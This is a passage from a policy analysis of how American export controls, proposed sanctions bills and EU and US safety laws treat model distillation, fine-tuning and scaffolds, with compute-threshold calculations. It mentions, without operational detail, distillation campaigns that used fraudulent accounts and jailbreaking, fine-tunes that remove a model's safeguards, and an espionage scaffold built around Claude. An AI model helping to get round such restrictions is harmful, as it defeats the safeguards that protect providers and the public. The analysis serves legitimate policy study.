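X was also the threshold below which a closed model was exempt, however far its training compute exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model that was weaker than one they could download. This put the marginal-risk comparison into law, along with its usual weakness, which is that earlier transfers can raise the baseline. Had the rival distilled the flaw-finder and published a student that did as well on the usual benchmarks, X could have risen enough to exempt the flaw-finder's own weights. BIS's explanation did not distinguish between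 published models developed independently and those distilled from a controlled one.

### Why distillation escaped it

Distillation mostly fell outside the rule, which imposed "no new restrictions" on APIs. BIS presented this as an advantage because foreigners could keep using the best American models while the weights stayed somewhere secure, and the provider's safeguards would help prevent dangerous uses. The rule also did not affect scaffolds connected to a model through an API.

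The rule could have covered the student's own weights, but only if the student was closed and its own training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. That total included all stages of training but not "the collection and curation of the input training data". BIS did not explain whether that phrase covered the computing used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that a model writes. It was therefore unclear whether a student's total would have included the computing its teacher used to answer the questions.

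The ambiguity matters very little. Engineers usually estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and generating text takes about two. Suppose the rival collects 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each (8 billion tokens in total) from a teacher model with a trillion parameters and uses them to fine-tune a student model with 32 billion.

Training the student: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations

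Generating the answers: 2 × 10¹² × (8 × 10⁹) = 1.6 × 10²² operations

Together these come to less than 0.02% of the 10²⁶-operation threshold. Even generating 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range for the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026, would have taken such a teacher about 8 × 10²³ operations, or 0.8% of the threshold. If the student started as a closed model, its original training would count too, but distillation would still add almost nothing to the total.

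A threshold in operations measures the computing used to train a model, and distillation is attractive because it avoids most of that computing. Even if BIS had clarified its treatment of synthetic data, the rule might not have covered any more student models. To cover them, BIS would have needed a test based on what a student model could do or where its training data came from.

DeepSeek's success in fine-tuning smaller models on R1's answers also casts doubt on BIS's claim that a rival needs thousands of advanced chips. However, Alibaba and Meta had already used a great deal of computing power to train those models, so the claim holds better for training a base model than for adding a skill to it.

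The rule came closer to covering distillation when the rival rented its chips. According to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025), it created a presumption that certain cloud computing services would result in the unlicensed export of a controlled model. An American cloud company would therefore have had to worry about a Chinese customer training a very large model on its servers, whatever the source of the training data.

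### The end of 4E091

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal opinion from Congress's audit office. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule rescinded it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule as saying that the earlier one "has never been enforced".

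The National Law Review (2026) reports that this rescission removed both 4E091 and the related control on weights produced abroad. The United States therefore no longer has a control written for model weights. A company sending closed weights to China must still check who will receive them and how they will be used, because the general restrictions on users and uses remain. But treating distillation "like an export of weights" would now achieve much less than under the 2025 rule.

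### Eighteen days without foreign users

On 12 June 2026 BIS sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that a stated export now needs a licence. The letter required a licence for any foreign person's access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide. BIS granted a partial exemption on 26 June and withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

A shutdown that also affected Americans is easier to understand given how difficult it is for an AI company to apply the category "foreign person." The category includes a French student in Boston but generally excludes a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States. A provider rarely knows a customer's immigration status, though it might know their billing address.

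The letter depended on two doubtful legal steps. The first was to treat the models, or something a user learns from them, as technology or software under the export regulations. Mayer Brown noted, however, that the Commerce Department had not identified an item that the technology was for.

The other step was to treat use of a model through an API as a release of the model, although the customer sees only its answers. If an answer contained controlled technology, that would justify controlling that answer, but it would not obviously justify requiring a licence for every conversation, including unrelated ones.

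The letter also departed from the Bureau of Industry and Security's recent policy. In the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, the bureau had argued that restricting weights while allowing API access could "unlock the beneficial uses" of advanced models while reducing the risks. Seventeen months later, it restricted API access to two models. Foreign customers now needed a licence even to query the models, although the 2025 rule would have let foreign engineers at American AI companies handle the weights themselves without one.

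BIS said that the letter did not need interagency review, whereas it had spent a year working on the AI Diffusion Rule with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. A letter is much faster, which could be valuable if a provider discovered the day after releasing a model that it was dangerous. But a new interpretation of "release" could affect every company that sells access to a model, and other departments might have noticed the problem with the phrase "any foreign person" before millions of people lost access.

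The withdrawal left open whether API access can be a release, because BIS can withdraw a letter without giving up the interpretation behind it. The withdrawal may also complicate *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the lawsuit that followed, because American courts are generally reluctant to rule on an order that is no longer in force. A claimant can sometimes continue if the government seems likely to repeat the order or if money is at stake.

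While it was in force, the letter restricted distillation and scaffolding more directly than anything else BIS has done. A Chinese developer could not lawfully collect answers from the two models, and foreign scaffolds built on them stopped working. But the letter did this by banning all foreign use of the models, most of which involved neither distillation nor scaffolding. It could not affect student models already trained on earlier answers, or anyone fine-tuning an open-weight model. Its terms also allowed an American to keep collecting answers, though the ordinary export rules on technology would have determined whether that person could send those answers abroad.

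A narrower licence requirement would not have stopped developers that use fraudulent accounts, because they will not apply for a licence. The shutdown stopped them only because it applied to everyone.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress wanted to give BIS clearer powers over technology that people use without receiving it. The Remote Access Security Act would confirm the bureau's authority over remote access to controlled items, according to IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a vendor's blog post. It had not become law as of 18 November, and it will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

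Despite its broader title, the Senate version covered only infrastructure as a service, in which a customer rents computers and installs its own software. It did not cover managed platforms, where the cloud company runs more of the training process for the customer. Under this text, BIS could have required a licence if the rival rented bare servers to train its student, but not if it used a managed service. IAPS recommended closing this gap.

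Querying a model through an API is even further from renting a server, so the Senate text almost certainly would not have covered it. A broader version might not help much, because the bill concerned access to *controlled* items and the list has had no entry for models since 4E091 was removed. BIS would first have to create a new entry or classify the model under an existing entry for something else.

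### Renting chips instead of buying them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 without waiting for Congress. Interim final rules take effect before the agency has considered public comments, and this one came into force three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

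Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand. Introl reports that the Chinese company INF Tech, for example, rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, a rating that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has a rating of 15,832, so the threshold is

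12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or 334 of the newer B200. At the B200's rating, INF Tech's 2,300 chips would come to about seven times the threshold. Linked data centres count together, so a company can't avoid the rule by renting 400 H100s at each of two sites that share their work.

BIS expects chip sellers to find out how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The rule also applies to data centre operators. An operator that starts renting computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company needs a licence, even if it bought the chips years ago. An operator that was already doing so has 90 days from the rule's start, or until 17 February 2027, to get one.

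BIS also claims that a 2023 control already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. The *National Law Review* piece treats this as a retroactive ban, and its complaint has some merit. According to Mondaq, BIS wrote in October 2023 that it was still considering how to respond to rented computing, which it would have had little reason to say if it had just imposed a control.

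The legal authority for the new rule is uncertain for a similar reason. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed a new statute to regulate remote access. BIS has partly avoided the problem by regulating the chips, which are undoubtedly controlled items, and treating a change in their use as a transfer that needs permission. A court might accept this for a company that exports chips but be more doubtful about a foreign operator that only sells computing time.

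### How much distillation fits under the threshold

The new threshold is low for a company that wants to build a leading model but very high for one that wants to distil a skill. Dividing the H100's rating by 16, the length in bits of numbers commonly used in training, gives a top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second. If 758 of them run at 40% of that speed, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The times are then

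A model at the old 10²⁶ threshold: 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than ten years

The rival's 32-billion-parameter student: 1.5 × 10²¹ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 5,000 seconds, or under an hour and a half

A single server with eight H100s could train the student in under six days. Even with 400 billion tokens instead of 8 billion, 758 chips could train it in about three days. Real training runs lose time to failures and false starts, but not enough to change the comparison. The comparison also holds for small fine-tuning jobs without a teacher, such as those in the protein experiments.

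The rule could still slow a Chinese developer that relies on distillation for part of its training, because training the base model and the later reinforcement learning take far more computing than distillation does. This fits the report that restrictions on rented computing could further delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The constraint would apply equally to a developer that had never trained on an American model's answers.

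The licence requirement can also apply to scaffolds, because it covers computing power used to run a model as well as to train one. A Chinese company running thousands of agents in Malaysia might therefore need permission, but a small group making fifty attempts at one break-in would use far too little computing power to reach the threshold.

### Customers who train or supply models

The rule does mention models, to stop Chinese companies from using intermediaries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it applies when a data centre's customer is based in an unrestricted country but trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) likewise describes a licence requirement where a customer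 uses rented computing to train or supply models for such companies. If the rival hired a firm in Singapore to train its student on 1,000 rented H100s, the rule would still apply even if the rival was not a party to the rental contract.

Neither law firm's summary mentions distillation. The provisions they describe depend on who gets the computing power or the model and how much computing is involved, so they apply in the same way to a student model trained on the flaw-finder's answers and one trained on Wikipedia.

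The words "provides models" could nevertheless bring some distillation under the rule. Suppose the flaw-finder's provider runs it in a Norwegian data centre and sells API access to the rival in China. If answering the rival's questions amounts to providing it with a model, the chips used to answer them might count towards the 12 million. The National Law Review says the control covers indirect access to computing power, including through an intermediary, which supports this reading because the rival is making the Norwegian chips work on its behalf. But the rival never receives the model, and BIS has long distinguished between using software on somebody else's server and receiving it.

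The narrower reading seems more natural, since a rule about chips would be a strange way to regulate ordinary API customers. The broader reading would also be difficult to apply. The chips that serve the rival also serve thousands of other customers, so someone would have to work out what share of them the rival was using. The chip supplier would have to identify the AI company using the data centre, and then that company's customers, whose accounts may be in false names.

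Even the broader reading would not cover the most obvious case, in which the rival uses a model hosted in the United States. The *National Law Review* piece points out that the new data centre control applies only to chips outside the country. If the flaw-finder runs on servers in Virginia, the rival can query it from Shanghai without the rule applying to the provider, however many chips the answers require.

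## American measures against unauthorised distillation

Export controls do not cover most distillation, so American officials and legislators have looked for other ways to stop it when it is unauthorised. Most of their measures treat it as theft. They would punish foreign companies that take a model's answers without permission, but would not require the provider to get a licence before selling those answers.

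### Whether it is already illegal

A provider that catches a customer training a rival model could sue for breach of contract, unauthorised computer access, theft of trade secrets or copyright infringement. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, finds a serious weakness in each of these claims.

A provider's most direct claim is for breach of contract. The big providers' terms forbid customers to train competing systems on outputs, but they bind only the people who agreed to them. If a contractor in California collects 500,000 of the flaw-finder's answers and sells them to the rival, the provider can sue the contractor, but the rival may not have breached any contract. A rival that signed up under a false name did accept the terms, but the provider would have to identify it before suing.

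The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits access without authorisation. Tiwari argues that a customer with a paid account and a valid key has authorisation and is merely using it for a forbidden purpose. This is persuasive for an honest account, but less so for the thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleges were used in distillation campaigns. Anthropic could argue that it never authorised those users. A court would then have to decide whether access gained by lying on a sign-up form counts as unauthorised.

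Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. The flaw-finder's weights may qualify, but its answers are harder to protect because the provider sends them to anyone who pays. Tiwari sees a possible solution in *Compulife v. Newman*, a dispute between insurance software companies. The defendants had hired a hacker to copy 43 million insurance quotes from Compulife's public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret, and that it might be improper to use a bot to collect far more quotes than a person could.

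The comparison with distillation is imperfect. Compulife gave the public only implicit permission to look up quotes on its website, whereas an API customer pays for express permission to send requests. The quotes also came from an existing database, while the flaw-finder writes most of its answers only when asked. A provider would probably have a better case over reasoning it hides, because it could at least show it had tried to keep that text secret.

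Copyright looks like the weakest claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. On Tiwari's reading, the answers a distiller collects therefore have no copyright protection. Anthropic would also find it awkward to argue that training on others' text is infringement, since it persuaded a court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training its models on lawfully obtained books was fair use.

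Tiwari's November 2026 review cites no lawsuit over distilling a language model and relies on analogies with other disputes. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit when it published its accusations in February. Until somebody sues, it will be unclear how much of this conduct existing law forbids.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments a memorandum on "adversarial distillation". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memorandum's central claim that foreign entities based mainly in China are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Under the memorandum, the government will tell American companies who is doing this and how, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. It will also "explore a range of measures"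 to hold the foreign actors accountable.

None of this creates a penalty or gives anyone outside the government a new duty. The memorandum doesn't name the companies it accuses, according to Defense One (2026). IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the memorandum recognises a legitimate role for distillation, including in developing open-weight models, but criticises it for not specifying which legal powers the government would use against offenders.

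Kratsios also conceded that models made through such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. His concession deserves some weight because he had every reason to make the threat sound serious. It is also consistent with the laboratory evidence, in which student models usually closed only part of the gap with their teachers. But it concerns overall performance, and a student could still be nearly as good as its teacher at one dangerous task.

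Some coverage made the conduct sound more plainly criminal than the memorandum did. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. The passage in Asia Times instead describes tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (wording prompts to get round a model's restrictions). Breaking into a network would clearly violate the computer-access law, but opening an account under a false name may not.

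### The House bill

The fullest attempt to define the offence is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. Its term for unauthorised distillation is a "model extraction attack", which means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

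- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs or interactions to build or improve another model

Under the bill, distillation counts as an attack only if the teacher is a closed model with an American owner. Training on an open-weight model's answers is therefore not an attack, even if the developer's licence forbids it.

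Suppose the rival opens 500 accounts in false names and sends the flaw-finder a million code samples. The false names satisfy the second condition, and the provider's terms probably satisfy the third. Officials would still have to show that the rival wanted the answers for training, which they can't observe directly. The House bill lets them infer this purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries, a focus on one capability, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. Anthropic's account of the MiniMax campaign describes roughly this kind of evidence, including that traffic suddenly moved to a new Claude model.

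A large security company might also send a million code samples from many accounts, all about software flaws, so these signs alone are weak evidence. They are much stronger evidence if the accounts are in false names.

The bill does not cover training that complies with the provider's terms or has the owner's express permission. A company that pays the flaw-finder's provider for the right to train a smaller model on its answers is therefore exempt, wherever the company is based.

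The penalties apply to any "entity of concern", which includes any foreign person or company that is based in China or Russia, has a parent company there, or takes direction from a company there. The term also covers any foreign person who attempts an attack, so a French developer that distilled the flaw-finder without permission could face the same penalties as a Chinese one. Separate provisions cover foreign sellers of accounts that let entities of concern get round a provider's regional restrictions. Services that only disguise a user's location to protect free expression are exempt.

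Officials would have 180 days after the bill became law to determine who had conducted attacks or sold such accounts. They would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and report to Congress within 210 days, then update the report annually for three years. The bill as introduced gave much of this work to the State Department, but IAPS reports that an amendment moved it to the Commerce Department, which already runs export controls.

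A company named as an attacker on the new list would face no automatic penalty. A committee of officials from several agencies would vote separately on whether to add it to BIS's Entity List. The President could also block the company's property and transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law. This would be harsher than being added to the Entity List because it could stop payments and prevent Americans from doing business with the company.

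The provision on the Entity List appears to contain a drafting flaw. It requires a vote only on attackers that officials identify while monitoring new attacks after their first assessment. That assessment can take 180 days, and the deadline for the vote is day 210. If officials took the full 180 days, the required vote would cover only 30 days of new activity and would leave out the campaigns that prompted the bill. The President could still impose sanctions for the earlier attacks, and BIS could still list the companies under its existing powers.

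The process would also be too slow to stop a rival from training a student model. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first assessment would be due at the end of June. Sanctions could make the next distillation campaign less attractive, but the rival would keep the model it had already trained.

Penalties could also hurt American businesses that had nothing to do with the distillation. Just Security, which supports such penalties, warns that an Entity List designation would burden cloud companies with checks on their customers. Full sanctions could create legal problems for American firms whose products rely on Chinese open-weight models.

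### The Senate bill and the defence package

In August, Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues, two of them Democrats, introduced a tougher Senate version of the House bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act, S. 5252). It defines the offence in almost the same way, but it requires officials to add the attackers they identify to the Entity List and requires the President to impose sanctions. The President could waive either penalty after certifying to Congress that the waiver was in the national interest. BLADE also applies to attackers that officials identify in the first assessment, which avoids the apparent flaw in the House bill.

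Just Security had argued in the spring for the House bill's approach of making sanctions optional, so that the President could threaten them and then hold back if a Chinese developer abandoned its fraudulent accounts. The concern that mandatory penalties would weaken this bargaining power is reasonable, but the waiver preserves much of it. Officials would also keep some discretion under BLADE because the penalties apply only to companies they have identified. An administration that wanted to avoid a confrontation with Beijing could set a high standard of proof for identifying them.

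Neither bill had become law by early December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. In June Huizenga proposed attaching it to a larger bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), but in November Tiwari still described it as awaiting progress. The U.S. Senate referred BLADE to its Banking Committee on 5 August.

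BLADE's best chance of passing in 2026 was the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate was deadlocked over whether to begin debate (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists BLADE among the measures whose provisions legislators were circulating for the final package. Congressional leaders settled which export measures to attach in early December, and *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) names three bills about chips and chipmaking equipment, but not BLADE. BLADE had probably been left out, though Congress had yet to publish the text.

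Lau and colleagues report that any bill reintroduced in January will face Democratic majorities in both chambers. The proposals could still pass, since the House committee vote was unanimous and BLADE has sponsors from both parties.

### Guidance and cooperation between companies

A milder bill from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, to develop voluntary guidance on detecting and preventing distillation attacks. NIST would have 180 days to start consulting companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. It would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill doesn't say when it must establish them. As of early December, the latest reported step was the bill's referral to the House science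 committee.

NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate work with open models, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The two sanctions bills already contain a definition, so if Congress passed all three, companies might face one definition for penalties and another for technical standards. A technical definition could still be useful, because the one in the sanctions bills depends on permission and credentials and doesn't help an engineer recognise a suspicious pattern of requests.

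Representative Pat Harrigan, one of the sponsors, told Johnson that by distilling American models, foreign competitors can stay 6 to 12 months behind American developers for "5 to 10% of the spend". Johnson doesn't explain where that estimate comes from or whether it includes the cost of the student's base model.

American companies may also be reluctant to share information about attacks because competition law restricts cooperation between rivals. Just Security reports that uncertainty about what the law allows has limited exchanges between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A Senate bill announced in July would let companies cooperate more against security threats but still prohibit price-fixing and other anticompetitive conduct, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). This might help more quickly than sanctions, because a provider that identified a network of fraudulent accounts could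 warn the others, and they could block it before it moved to their models.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Commits the government to sharing information, developing defences and considering penalties | Issued in April; creates no penalties |
| H.R. 8283 | Identifies foreign attackers; permits listing and sanctions | Approved by a House committee; not law |
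| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Identifies foreign attackers; requires listing and sanctions unless waived | In a Senate committee; apparently left out of the defence package |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary NIST standards | Referred to a House committee |

### Accusations and diplomacy

While Congress considered penalties, the administration mostly relied on warnings. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to raise the conduct of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with other governments, and sent a formal message to Beijing. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

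The public accusations also became more specific. On 22 July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). This conflicts with Lambert's view that Fable 5 probably came out too late to influence Kimi K3. The government may have had records of access to Fable that Lambert had not seen, but outsiders can't judge the accusation without them. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory that, according to Tiwari, called industrial-scale distillation by six Chinese AI companies a national security threat.

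The Chinese officials who defended distillation in July were right that it is a standard technique, but that doesn't answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. An academic commentary from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai goes further, presenting the White House memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls driven by American unease about China's progress in AI, especially its open-source models. The commentary does not represent Beijing's official position.

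The threats had not produced a clear example of a penalty. In April a House committee on competition with China wanted the Commerce Department to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List, and wanted cases of unauthorised distillation referred to prosecutors, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. BIS could already list companies without waiting for either bill. On 23 November the department listed the data centre company Megaspeed and six other companies from Southeast Asia, but Lau and colleagues report those additions as part of a controversy over chip exports and do not link them to distillation. It is not clear from the public record whether the government has listed any company specifically for distillation.

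### What a law against theft leaves out

Unlike the 2025 rule on model weights, the two sanctions bills, H.R. 8283 and BLADE, don't directly restrict what a provider chooses to share, and neither requires a licence to sell a model's answers. If the flaw-finder's provider let a Chinese company train on every answer the model produced, both bills would treat this as lawful distillation. A provider could also make some distillation lawful by deleting a sentence from its terms of service, as long as the customer used honest credentials and didn't bypass any controls.

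The definition also doesn't depend on how dangerous the extracted skill is. Unauthorised copying of a closed model's skill at writing advertising slogans would count as an attack, but authorised distillation of its hacking skill would not. Under the House bill, officials could consider the danger when deciding on penalties, but BLADE's penalties would be mandatory regardless of the danger. This approach suits the aim of protecting American companies' investment, which the bills list among their aims, but it is poorly suited to containing dangerous abilities.

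The penalties could nevertheless restrict the export of answers indirectly. If the rival were on the Entity List, an American provider might need a licence to send it any answer that contained technology covered by the export regulations. Full sanctions would probably prevent the provider from selling the rival any access to the model. The rival would then lose its lawful uses of the model, such as running scaffolds on it, as well as the ability to distil it. But these restrictions would apply only after officials had identified the rival as an attacker.

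Neither bill mentions fine-tuning or scaffolds. The security firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records of software flaws is outside the definition, because it has extracted nothing from a closed model. A foreign firm that fine-tuned a model on the flaw-finder's answers without permission would be covered, but only because that kind of fine-tuning is also distillation. The exclusion for authorised training applies to models that customers fine-tune through the provider's own service.

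A foreign company that builds a scaffold around the flaw-finder would normally fall outside the definition of a model extraction attack too, even if it uses false accounts and breaks into networks, because it isn't trying to build or improve another model. The espionage group that built a framework around Claude in 2025 did something much more harmful than copying a coding style, but based on Anthropic's account, its operation would not have met the definition. Other laws cover the break-ins.

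Some uses of scaffolds are harder to classify. Suppose the rival uses the flaw-finder as a coding agent to write the software that trains its student, but never trains the student on the flaw-finder's answers. The bills cover extracting capabilities to "develop" another model, and some providers' terms may forbid using interactions for that purpose. An official could argue that the rival extracted the flaw-finder's programming ability, though it is more natural to say that the rival only used it.

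The provisions on account sellers apply more widely. Both bills define a seller by whether it gives an entity of concern access that the provider's location rules forbid, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. A Chinese reseller could therefore face sanctions even if its customers only ran scaffolds. But a reseller in Singapore with no Chinese owner or controller might escape BLADE's penalties, because they apply only to people and companies that meet the separate definition of a "person of concern".

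Both bills also omit distillation by Americans. xAI, for example, distilled OpenAI's models but can't be an entity of concern because it is an American company. Tiwari regards this as the main gap and wants Congress to prohibit large-scale extraction designed to replicate a competitor's model, whoever does it. The same gap protects the California contractor. Officials could put the rival on the attackers list for having "directed" an attack if it had hired the contractor to collect the answers, but they would have a weaker case if it had only bought a file that the contractor had already collected.

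A developer could avoid the bills altogether by training on the answers of a model that another developer had already distilled. If the other developer published the distilled model's weights, that model would no longer be closed, so training on its answers would not count as an attack. According to an analysis cited by Just Security, abilities already spread this way among Chinese developers, and penalties aimed at particular companies cannot easily stop it.

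## When safety laws count a modified or distilled model

The American sanctions bills depend on whether somebody took a model's answers without permission. Permission matters much less in AI safety laws, which require the developer of a powerful model to take steps such as testing it for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents. When somebody makes a new model from an old one, officials have to decide whether it counts as a separate model and who is responsible for it. The European Union, California and New York decide this mainly by the amount of compute used in training.

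Suppose the flaw-finder took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and its provider has published the weights. The security firm fine-tunes a copy with another 10²³ FLOP. The rival generates answers with the flaw-finder and trains a student model on them from scratch, using 10²⁴ FLOP. The small software company puts an unmodified copy inside a new scaffold. All three companies sell the results in Europe, California and New York.

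### The European one-third test

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The provider of any such model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model also poses "systemic risk", the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

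The flaw-finder is well over the higher threshold, so its provider owes both sets of duties. Publishing the weights under an open licence would remove some of the paperwork for a less powerful model, but not for one with systemic risk. The provider can try to show that the flaw-finder is not among the most advanced models, but it can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

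The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself. The Commission's principle is that this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is

Compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

A third of the flaw-finder's original training compute is 10²⁵ FLOP. The security firm used 1% of that amount, so it has no obligations as a model provider.

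If the firm doesn't know how much compute went into training the flaw-finder and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a third of 10²³ for a model without systemic risk). The firm is still far below this cutoff. But a company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would become a provider under it, and would not if it knew the flaw-finder's actual training compute. A developer that publishes its training compute therefore lets others use more compute to modify its model before they become providers.

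A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must also notify the Commission and manage the risk.

The Commission uses a fraction instead of a fixed number because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. This is a good reason for the allowance to grow with a model's size, but training compute also depends on how much text the model learned from. If two models have the same number of parameters but one trained on three times as much text, identical fine-tuning takes the same compute on both, yet the model that trained on more text gets three times the allowance. A company could modify a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, using another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without becoming a provider. That is nine times the compute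 at which the law would presume systemic risk in a new model.

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". The protein experiments suggest that dangerous changes can take far less compute than the test requires, although those models were much smaller than the flaw-finder.

The test is only indicative, so the European Commission could argue that a small fine-tune that removed the flaw-finder's safeguards had significantly changed its systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* makes that argument harder, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. Neither document binds the EU's Court of Justice. The security firm can probably rely on the test, but a firm whose business was removing safeguards would be taking a risk by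 doing so.

The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider is still responsible for foreseeing the effects of smaller ones. Before publishing the weights, the flaw-finder's provider should therefore have assessed what a stranger could do to the model with 10²³ FLOP, much as OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to see how dangerous others could make it.

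The Commission decides case by case who has modified a model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the provider might therefore count as the modifier if it trains the customised version and keeps it on its own computers, even though the customer chose the data. The extra training would then be part of the existing model's lifecycle, and the provider's existing duties would cover it.

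### Counting the student's compute

The rival used 10²⁴ FLOP to train its student model. That is enough to make the student a general-purpose model and the rival its provider, with the basic duties, but it is only a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP that triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

But the rival may have to count more than the training compute. When checking a model against the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, a provider must count the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, including data it discards. If the rival generated 100 answers and kept the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It need not count the compute behind publicly available synthetic data, because the Commission says such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. It also need not count the compute used to train a "parent" model used in distillation, so it can leave out the flaw-finder's 3 × 10²⁵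 FLOP.

A flaw-finder with a trillion parameters would need about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range for the February campaigns. Adding that brings the student's total to

10²⁴ + 8 × 10²³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The rival would have to generate 4.5 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many, to bring the total to 10²⁵. A rival that bought its answers through an API would also struggle to calculate this total, because providers of closed models often keep parameter counts secret. The guidelines allow a 30% error, but a customer's guess could easily be off by more.

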